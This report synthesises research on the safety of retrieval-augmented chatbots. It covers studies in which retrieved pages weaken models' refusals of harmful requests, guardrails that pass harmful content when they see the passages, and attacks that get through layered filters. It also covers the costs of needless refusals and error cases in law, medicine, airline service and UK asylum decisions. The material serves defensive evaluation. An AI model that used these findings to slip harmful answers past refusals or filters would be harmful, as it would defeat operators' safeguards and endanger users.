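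The choice of questions may explain much of this difference. An and colleagues included writing tasks, such as a misleading speech, for which any passage on the subject can supply material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked only for information and made sure the on-topic documents didn't contain it. They also left out legal, financial and medical advice, because what counts as harmful there depends heavily on the setting. Legal and financial advice were among Llama-3-8B's weakest categories in the earlier study, even without passages. One study used one judge and the other used three, which may have widened the gap further.

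The choice of models matters too. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests along with real web pages, which ranged from warnings against the act to material that would help someone carry it out. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the models read | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
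| Irrelevant pages | 1.72 |
| Relevant pages opposing the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages enabling the act | 2.91 |

Even pages that opposed the act made the models more harmful on average, while irrelevant pages did not. In one example, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a threatening message but wrote one after reading a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens. When the researchers hid the words specific to the dangerous topic, the model refused again, although the page still argued against the act. A page's topic therefore seems to have mattered separately from its advice.

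Four of the eight models belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family, which also produced the exception in the newer benchmark. In the published scores, opposing pages raised harmfulness by an average of 0.70 points for the Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four. The strength of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the model, but it isn't confined to Qwen, since An and colleagues tested no Qwen models and still found large increases.

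These results suggest that operators should worry most about documents that contain a harmful answer. Harmless documents on the same subject pose a smaller risk that varies between models, and irrelevant ones add little or no risk. A retriever is designed to find relevant documents, so a better one will not remove this risk and may increase it.

### Chatbots that decide when to search

The simplest RAG chatbots search once for every question. In a search agent, the model decides whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the web. On a set of plainly unsafe requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with one of the two web agents. The refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model,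 fell from 96% without retrieval to 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with web access.

The answers became less safe, but often by less than you would expect from the refusal rates. On a scale where 5 is completely safe, GPT-4o-mini's average fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 with Wikipedia. The judge must have rated many of the answers that replaced refusals as harmless or nearly so.

Results were worse on a second set of requests, harmful tasks for web agents. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B vector search over Wikipedia, its refusal rate fell from 82% to 36%. A version of the same model with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed refused more than that without retrieval, at 54% of the tasks.

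Yu and colleagues attribute such declines to the mere presence of retrieved text. A single document was enough to lower refusals, and a much more accurate retriever made little difference. But they measured the retriever's accuracy on a separate set of factual claims, and their agents always searched for something related to the user's request. They didn't test deliberately irrelevant documents, which didn't lower refusals in the two 2026 studies. Their results fit equally well with the view that relevant text weakens refusals.

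The researchers also instructed the agents to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On the harmful web tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with one web agent from 57% to 73%, close to the 75% it reached without retrieval. But on the plainly unsafe requests, the same instructions lowered its refusal rate with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%. An operator therefore can't assume that a sensible instruction will help, even if it has helped the same model before.

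*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared search agents directly with simple RAG, again using Wikipedia. On 919 harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 16.2% without retrieval, 44.3% with simple RAG and 29.1% as a search agent. Simple RAG adds passages to every request, whereas an agent can refuse without searching. However, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters did worse as an agent, giving harmful answers to 12.7% of requests, compared with 9.9% with simple RAG.

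Training the Qwen agent to answer factual questions better raised its rate of harmful answers to 32.4%. Blocking searches with unsafe queries lowered the rate only to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents from the results lowered it only to 31.7%. The small effect of removing documents is to be expected, given An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers came with harmless passages.

Further training worked much better. Zhan and colleagues trained the agent on both factual questions and harmful requests, and rewarded it for safe queries and safe, helpful answers. The share of requests it answered harmfully fell to 2.2%, while its accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed at 54.9%. Part of the improvement came from searching less, since the agent searched for 21.8% of the harmful requests, down from 72.8%. The method was less effective on a model with 3 billion parameters, which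 still gave harmful answers to 14.3% of requests.

These results show that retrieval need not make a model unsafe if its developers train it for the task. Most operators of RAG chatbots cannot do this training because they use another company's model. They can add guardrails, although retrieved text can cause errors in those too.

### Evidence on commercial models

An and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which operators have largely replaced. Newer evidence on commercial models is more limited. Nawal and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on six models accessed through commercial services, at least five of which date from 2025 or earlier. Relevant pages that opposed the requested act raised the harmfulness scores of all six. The scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by less than 0.1 points, and these models still refused most requests outright. DeepSeek-V3's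 score rose by 0.22 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61, more than the average for the open models.

Providers' terms of service make it harder for outsiders to fill this gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending their questions would have broken those terms, and they feared being banned. They have released the benchmark and ask researchers with internal access to such models to run it and publish the results.

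## Filters around the model and how their failures combine

An operator who cannot retrain the generator can still add checks around it. A second check adds safety only if it catches problems the first one misses, and the operator can't tell whether it does from each check's separate error rate.

### What each layer has to go on

*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the US research organisation MITRE, identifies six points at which an operator can intervene, from processing the question to displaying the answer. The main automatic layers in a RAG chatbot receive different inputs, which limits what each can stop.

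| Layer | What it receives | What it can stop | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query filter | The question | Openly harmful requests | What the retriever will find |
| Question router | The question | High-stakes questions, by sending them to a prewritten reply or a person | Such a question in unexpected wording |
| Retrieval filter | Passages, their labels and the user's rights | Restricted or unapproved documents | An error in an approved document |
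| Answer filter | The answer, usually with the question | Harmful text, whatever its source | A harmless-looking answer that is wrong |
| Groundedness check | The answer and the passages | Claims that the passages don't support | A false or missing passage |

Suppose the retriever has again found only the usual dose of saxagliptin. The question is legitimate, the document is approved, "5 mg once daily" looks harmless, and the passage supports it. The wrong answer passes all five layers unless the router sends questions about doses elsewhere.

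Filters also miss some of the harmful requests they are meant to catch. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran safety classifiers on 669,280 requests to write misinformation. Many of the requests didn't fit any of the classifiers' categories of harm. One classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often more than 30% in other languages.

### The Swiss cheese model

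Stanley and Lettie use the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model to explain the case for several layers of protection. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. Harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

Multiplying the failure rates of the safety layers gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. Harm occurs once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if the techniques always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai discuss ways of making AI models themselves safe, but the same arithmetic applies to filters.

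Real filters usually fall between these extremes. For two filters that examine the same text, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the share of harmful cases that both miss:

$$M = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, and *σ* measures how much each filter's results vary from case to case. If each filter misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, then both values of *σ* are 0.3 and *M* is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.5%.

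| Correlation | Missed by both filters | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two filters' misses, the second filter still cuts the misses from 100 per 1,000 harmful cases to 55, but an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 10. A weaker filter can be the better addition if its misses are independent of the first filter's. One that misses 30% of harmful cases would then leave only 30 misses per 1,000.

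### Why filters miss the same things

Many guardrails are language models, and some share a base model. *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original. Using both would probably add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models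 Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These two studies concern factual questions, not verdicts about harm, so they matter most for an operator who uses a second model to check whether answers are correct. If that model makes the same factual error as the generator, it will approve the mistake. The generator and checker are even more closely linked in the NCCoE chatbot, where the same model writes the answer and checks whether it is supported.

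A shared context can also cause two layers to fail at once. The generator and the groundedness check both rely on the retrieved passages, so the check offers no protection against a false dose planted in those passages, even if it runs on a different model.

Filters that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. For example, a set of 1,000 harmful answers might contain 900 plain ones and 100 subtle ones. If each of two unrelated filters misses 3% of the plain answers and 73% of the subtle ones, each misses 100 in all. About 54 answers, nearly all of them subtle, get past both filters, which is almost the same number as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

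Alotaibi and Ahmed found evidence of this effect when they placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model without retrieval, and ran automated attacks that tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a guard model, a language model trained to classify requests and responses. Among the other six, 71% of the correlation between failures disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily each request got an answer from the unprotected model.

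They also tested whether measurements of single layers predict the performance of the whole stack. For the six layers without the guard model, they counted the requests on which every layer had failed when tested separately, which already allows for overlap in the layers' failures. This count predicted that 47.3% of attacks would succeed, but 57.3% succeeded against the assembled stack. The layers run in sequence, and one layer can change the text that the next receives, so only an end-to-end test could give the true figure.

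### When the guardrail reads the passages too

A hospital can run a query filter on either the doctor's question as typed or the full text sent to the generator, which combines the question with the retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes for Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and for two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as guardrails.

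Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highest. For the test on answers, eight models wrote 54,179 responses, and the guardrails judged each one twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages. Because the question or answer being judged stayed the same, each guardrail should have given the same verdict both times.

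| | Verdicts on questions | Verdicts on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when passages were present, on average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% (in a sample of 150) |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guardrail on questions. The passages changed about 24% of its verdicts, and roughly nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, so it missed about 19 percentage points more of the harmful questions. On answers, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on questions but the least stable on answers. An operator therefore has to test a guardrail on whichever it will check, questions or answers.

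On questions, the passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe". She and colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless questions from tests of needless refusal. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts. A third of these changes were for the worse, and the rest corrected false alarms. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, which would help them clear harmless questions but also make them miss harmful ones. Verdicts on answers did not shift clearly in either direction.

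A single passage caused most of the changes in the guardrails' verdicts, and further passages added few. Relevant passages usually caused somewhat more changes than random ones, though Llama Guard 4 was less stable with random passages. Replacing BM25 with vector search reduced the changes, but many remained. The number of changes also depended on which model wrote the answer. Gemma-7B's answers led to the fewest changed verdicts in two guardrails and the most in GPT-oss-20B, and the researchers could not explain why.

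Neither remedy tested solved the problem. Having GPT-oss-120B reason more reduced the rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved passages reduced changed verdicts on answers for all five, but on questions for only three. For four of the five, it also increased the share of changed verdicts on questions that were changes for the worse.

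These results come from five guardrails and one collection of documents, and other guardrails may be steadier. But they add another reason to expect correlated failures, because harmless passages can make a generator more willing to answer harmful questions, as An and colleagues found, and the same passages can make a guardrail more lenient. Neither study measured how often both happen on the same question.

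The obvious precaution is to give the passages only to the groundedness check, which needs them, and not to the query and answer filters. An answer filter may still need the question, since "Yes, that amount would be enough" is dangerous only as a reply to certain questions. But the question can distort the verdict too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the accompanying prompt changed about 30% of the verdicts that WildGuard and several other guard models gave on answers. Models with separate templates for judging questions and answers largely avoided this.

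### What a blocked question costs

A filter can block a question that the generator would have answered safely and well. Because harmful questions are rare in most workplaces, these false alarms can outnumber the correct blocks. Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives 10,000 questions, ten of them harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop nine harmful questions and about 200 harmless ones. A second filter with the same rates and independent errors would stop at most one more harmful question, along with about 196 more harmless ones.

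False alarms are as hard to predict from tests of individual layers as misses are. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% expected from measurements of single layers. Such tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would be refused less often.

People dislike getting no answer, even when the alternative is a wrong one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, some messages declining to answer. Participants found the false answers less accurate and less satisfying than the correct ones, but more satisfying than no answer.

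When the system declined two of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusal messages from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it declined four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to be statistically reliable. Declining some questions did not make people trust the remaining answers more. The participants had nothing at stake, and a doctor might value caution more. In another experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A chatbot that withholds a dose might therefore do better to give the general guidance it can support.

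Neither experiment shows how often people rephrase a blocked question or take it elsewhere. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and each rewording is an independent attempt, someone who tries three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. A doctor whose legitimate question is blocked may turn to a public chatbot that has no access to the hospital's guidelines. That chatbot might give a worse answer than the one the filter blocked, but the hospital would still record the block as a risky answer prevented.

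### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Checks also take time, which matters most when a chatbot streams its answers, displaying the words as the generator produces them. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails examine only complete text. An operator using such a guardrail can show the answer before checking it and remove it if it fails, but the doctor may already have read the dose. The operator can instead hold the answer back until the check is done, but if the answer is 160 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the generator produces 40 tokens per second, the screen stays blank for four seconds.

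In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose holding back one sentence or part of a sentence at a time. While the generator writes the next piece, the guardrail checks the answer so far, and the system displays only the pieces that have passed. Checking after every token would be faster, but they argue that such fragments carry too little meaning for a stable verdict.

One estimate of the delay from filter checks comes from replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds for each check. If the generator waited for every check, the delay was 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the checks ran while the generator was writing, only the last check added delay, which was 36 milliseconds at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

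Across five test sets, the guardrail caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. At that rate, a hospital using it would interrupt about 74 of every 1,000 safe answers. A guardrail that checks an answer in pieces can raise a false alarm at each one, and *FreoStream* (2026) also warns that wrongful blocking is a particular problem when a guardrail judges unfinished answers.

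These tests concerned harmful content, which is often detectable early in an answer, but a missing exception can be detected only once the answer is complete. For example, "The usual dose is 5 mg once daily" is fine if the next sentence gives the dose for poor kidney function, but dangerous if the answer ends there. A hospital that needs to check answers for completeness should therefore not stream answers about doses.

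### Whether the extra layers are worth having

Every layer adds complexity because it has to be maintained and tested, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that some layers add little else. Four of their seven safeguards each left the model's response unchanged for at least 770 of 800 attack prompts. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

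The guard model, by contrast, cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3% by itself. All seven filters together let through 2.3%, which is too close to 3% to show that the other six helped. A second kind of attack, with far fewer attempts, got past the guard model 19% of the time, so how well the guard model works depends on the attacker. Even so, it prevented most of the harm in the main test, and removing it for simplicity would have been a serious mistake.

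An operator can therefore start with the filter that prevents the most harm and add others only if they catch what it misses in tests of the whole system. The best additions use different information from the first filter. Stanley and Lettie suggest giving preapproved replies to specific high-stakes questions. The hospital could use a router to send every question about a drug dose to a table that its pharmacists maintain, with a row for each eGFR range. Unusual wording might cause both the router and the retriever to fail, so their failures would not be fully independent. But when the router recognised the saxagliptin question, the doctor would see the dose for poor kidney function even if the retriever had missed it.

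## Use in law, medicine and public administration: who catches a wrong answer

Once a wrong answer has passed every automatic check, only a person can stop it. Many operators show a link to the source and rely on the reader to check it, which makes the reader part of the system. But the link protects readers only if they open it, have time to read the page, and know enough to notice the mistake.

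### The correct page was one click away

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

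The tribunal's decision doesn't record whether Moffatt opened that page, but the law firm Lerners says he did not. He did telephone the airline the same day, but to find out how large the discount would be. An employee told him the fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way, and there is no evidence that they discussed when he had to apply.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

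The ruling comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an operator who could show careful testing might have a defence. A warning might also help, such as the advice in the British government's *About GOV.UK Chat* to double-check answers. The Air Canada decision mentions no such warning, so it doesn't settle whether one would have changed the result.

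It isn't known whether this chatbot used retrieval, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The message could have been a badly written stock reply. The case is therefore evidence about responsibility and reliance, but not about how often RAG chatbots make mistakes.

### How many errors a reader can catch

A simple formula shows how much protection a reader adds. Let *W* again be the share of answers that are wrong. Let *o* be the share of those wrong answers for which the reader opens the source, and *d* the share of the opened cases in which the reader then notices the error. The share of all answers that are wrong and still get past the reader is:

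$$U = W\,(1 - o\,d)$$

Suppose 5% of a hospital chatbot's answers are wrong, doctors open the source for half of them, and they notice 80% of the errors when they do. Then 3% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the doctors opened every source but noticed only 10% of the errors, the figure would be 4.5%, so opening more sources helps little when errors are hard to see.

How hard an error is to notice depends on its type. If the chatbot's answer gives one dose and the linked passage gives another, anyone who reads both carefully should notice. An outdated guideline or a missing exception is much harder to notice, because the linked page agrees with the answer.

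Readers may also check less as a chatbot improves. If one answer in 20 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, a doctor who notices every error spends an hour checking for each one found. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes five hours. The doctor might understandably stop checking, but that could cancel out a small improvement. In the hospital example, suppose a better retriever lowers the share of wrong answers from 5% to 4%, but doctors then open the source for a fifth of the wrong answers instead of half. Unnoticed wrong answers then rise from 3.0% to about 3.4% of all answers.

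### Legal research tools

Lawyers ought to be good at catching errors, since they are trained to read sources and have a professional duty to supervise their work. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the answers that legal tools give lawyers to check. They wrote or collected 202 questions about US law and registered them before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on how the tools performed. They put the questions to three commercial RAG products and to GPT-4 without a legal database, and reviewed the answers by hand.

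An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The three products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. The companies had advertised their products as avoiding hallucinations or as giving "hallucination-free" linked citations. LexisNexis's claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

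A lawyer who compared only overall hallucination rates would have missed that the two products with the lower rate, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, required very different amounts of caution. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses (refusals or correct answers without citations) to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete responses, roughly one in five Lexis+ AI answers contained a hallucination, compared with more than two in five for Ask Practical Law AI.

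A lawyer can open a cited case and still miss a wrong answer. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, which was real, had not been overturned, and described the *Casey* standard. The product displayed a favourable symbol beside that case. A lawyer who opened the case would have found support for the answer, and would have needed to know about the 2022 ruling to see the mistake.

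Magesh and colleagues consider misused cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but to catch a misused one, they have to read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

The error rates may leave out answers that missed an exception, because the researchers counted a partly correct answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question. But many of the questions were hard. Seventy concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and another 22 contained a false premise. A firm with simpler questions might have seen fewer errors.

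Magesh and colleagues tested the products but did not observe lawyers using them, so they could not measure how many errors lawyers would have caught. People outside a law firm may also catch errors. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up every case cited in a court filing, and a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. But when a client acts on advice without going to court, no opposing lawyer checks it.

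People who represent themselves are even worse off, especially if their question contains a mistake. For example, Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user's mistaken belief about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, and added more false information. A lawyer might well know that she had joined the majority, but someone who believed otherwise would have little reason to check an answer that matched their belief.

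These figures are out of date, since LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the researchers finished testing it in April 2024. Independent tests also depend on the companies' cooperation. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused three requests for access before it let the team test AI-Assisted Research. A firm buying a legal tool in 2026 should ask for results on the current version and try that version on the firm's own questions.

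### Medical answers, stage by stage

A hospital also can't tell from an overall error rate which part of its chatbot to repair. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, therefore had 18 medical experts examine each stage separately. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing examination, each with and without retrieval. The retriever supplied 16 passages per question from sources that included PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

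The experts made 80,502 judgements. They compared passages and answers with lists of facts that a correct answer had to include, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these facts.

| Stage and measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Retrieval: essential points that the passages supported | 33% | 33% |
| Selection: cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
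| Selection: relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Generation: answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Generation: answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Both models received the same passages, so their retrieval figures are the same. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. When relevant passages were available, the models overlooked many of them and often cited irrelevant ones instead. GPT-4o's answers with retrieval still covered 62.1% of the essential points that no passage supported, presumably by drawing on what it had learned in training.

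The results are stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. GPT-4o's drop of six percentage points was 12 answers out of 200. On a larger set of examination questions, its accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. The models date from 2024, and the retriever searched very broad collections. A hospital that indexed only its own guidelines might find relevant passages more often.

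A clinician would have had trouble using GPT-4o's sources to find false statements. On average, it gave 4.9 references per answer, of which 1.8 led to relevant retrieved passages and 2.6 to irrelevant ones. Of the statements that cited irrelevant passages, 95.2% were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. A clinician who rejected every statement with an irrelevant citation would have discarded about 20 true statements for each false one. For Llama, the ratio was about six to one. An "irrelevant" passage might still have supported the statement that cited it, because the experts judged relevance only against the essential points.

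Opening the references would have been more useful for spotting invented ones. Both models cited retrieved passages and also added references of their own. The researchers could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of the references GPT-4o added and 77.2% of those Llama added, or about 1% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of all Llama's.

Even experts found it hard to judge whether a statement was true. When two of them rated the same 972 statements, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.51, where 1 is complete agreement. False statements were rare, which tends to lower this measure and may partly explain the score. The experts had been asked to look for errors, so a doctor in the middle of a shift would probably catch fewer.

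Examining the stages separately did help the researchers improve the system. They added a filter that removed irrelevant passages and a step that used the model's first answer as a new search query. On the MedQA examination questions, Llama's accuracy with 16 passages changed as follows:

| Version of the system | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2% |
| Standard retrieval | 66.0% |
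| With the filter | 72.0% |
| With the new query | 73.4% |
| With both | 76.2% |

Across five test sets, neither change gave consistent gains alone. Together, they improved Llama's best results on all five, though the gain on one was not statistically significant. GPT-4o improved only on the two harder sets, as it already did well on the other three.

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of answers, and no clinician made a decision based on them. Their count of factual errors also weights a wrong dose and a wrong date equally. The count can help a hospital choose a retriever or a model, but the hospital would need to observe its own staff to learn how many patients a wrong answer would reach.

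### Asylum Policy Search

British asylum caseworkers decide whether people have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. They rely partly on country notes published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool for questions about these notes, and all asylum decision-makers have had access to it since July 2025.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that finds and summarises notes relevant to a case. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, GPT-4o generates the tool's text. The tool therefore does what a RAG chatbot does. But the evaluation doesn't describe how the tool ranks documents or how much of each note the model receives, so its weaknesses are hard to predict.

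The Home Office also uses GPT-4o in Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that condenses transcripts of applicants' interviews. That tool is given the transcript and doesn't have to search a collection, so its error rate is poor evidence about RAG. The published figures for the two tools are easy to confuse.

| | Asylum Policy Search | Asylum Case Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Notes on countries | One applicant's interview |
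| Full rollout | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Average time saved per case in the pilot | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| References to sources in the pilot | Yes | No |
| Evidence on accuracy | 5% of surveyed users not confident in it | Specialists removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete |

Critics have sometimes mixed up the tools. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) treats a complaint about missing references as being about the search tool, although the Home Office reported it for the summaries. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the group commissioned, also assumes that the search tool lacked references. In the pilot, users said the search tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

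The opinion's stronger objection is that the Home Office measured users' confidence in the search tool instead of its accuracy. Fifty decision-makers used the tool in the pilot and 39 answered the survey, so the 5% who lacked confidence were two people. Most of the others believed the answers represented the notes accurately, but a caseworker who has read only the answer can't know what it leaves out. The pilot of the summarisation tool had a better safeguard, because specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it.

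The Home Office also had reviewers check the quality of a sample of decisions, and they upheld a similar proportion of those made with and without the search tool. This is mildly reassuring, but it is unclear from the evaluation how large the sample was or whether reviewers searched the country notes for facts that an answer had omitted.

#### What caseworkers have to read

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original material. The Home Office, however, says it designed the search tool so that decision-makers cannot decide a case with it alone and need to access the full country note. A ministerial answer, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, says decision-makers must read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant.

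These statements are compatible. A country note is not specific to the claimant, so the duty to read the claimant's evidence may not cover it. A caseworker can also access a note without reading all of it, or read it without comparing it with the chatbot's answer.

A caseworker using a search tool might save 37 minutes by finding the right paragraph sooner, and still read that paragraph carefully. Interviewees in the pilot said the tool helped them find relevant information quickly. The legal opinion argues that the tools could hardly save time if caseworkers still considered all the source material carefully, which is too strong for a search tool. But the time saved is harder to reconcile with checking for omissions. If the paragraph says that the police generally protect a minority, and another section says that they don't in one province, the caseworker could confirm every word of the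 answer and still miss the exception.

In ten interviews after the pilot, decision-makers gave no sign of relying too heavily on the search tool. The sample is small, and people may not notice their own reliance on a computer. A better test would give caseworkers some answers with known errors and record how many they catch.

#### Checks after the rollout

Open Rights Group, which campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions, says the text from the search tool goes through no quality control. It based its October findings on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that subject experts continue to test the tool and that caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox. He said caseworkers had received comprehensive training on it, although there was no standard operating procedure.

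Both accounts may be right, because testing a tool with sample questions differs from checking the answers that caseworkers receive. An inbox for error reports collects only the errors that someone has noticed. If omissions are the main danger, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence of safety.

The summarisation tool shows how protection can weaken between a pilot and normal use. Specialists read every summary in the pilot, but Open Rights Group found that experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026. It also reports that the samples contained more errors than the pilot had. If 9% of summaries were still flawed, 1,000 summaries would include 90 flawed ones, and a random check of three would find 0.27 of these on average. Sampling at this rate might help to estimate the error rate over time, but it stops almost no errors from reaching a decision.

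Outsiders have few ways to settle these questions. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the department could withhold information requested about the evaluation of its pilots. The ruling doesn't show whether the tools are accurate.

### The same error rate in four settings

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong in each of the following settings. The risk still differs between them because it depends on what happens after someone reads the answer.

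| Wrong answer | First reader | Who else might catch it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case cited in a court filing | Lawyer | Opposing lawyer or judge | Often, before or after judgment |
| A drug dose on a ward | Doctor or nurse | Pharmacist, if one reviews the order | Not always |
| A country's conditions in an asylum case | Caseworker | Applicant's lawyer or an appeal judge | On appeal, if it comes to light before removal |
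| An airline's refund rule | Customer | Airline staff | Usually, with money |

The last row understates the burden on the customer. Air Canada was responsible for the error, but Moffatt had to do the work of getting it corrected. Although he had the chatbot's message as proof, applied within days and argued with the airline for months, he received a decision only after about 15 months. A less patient customer would probably have borne the loss.

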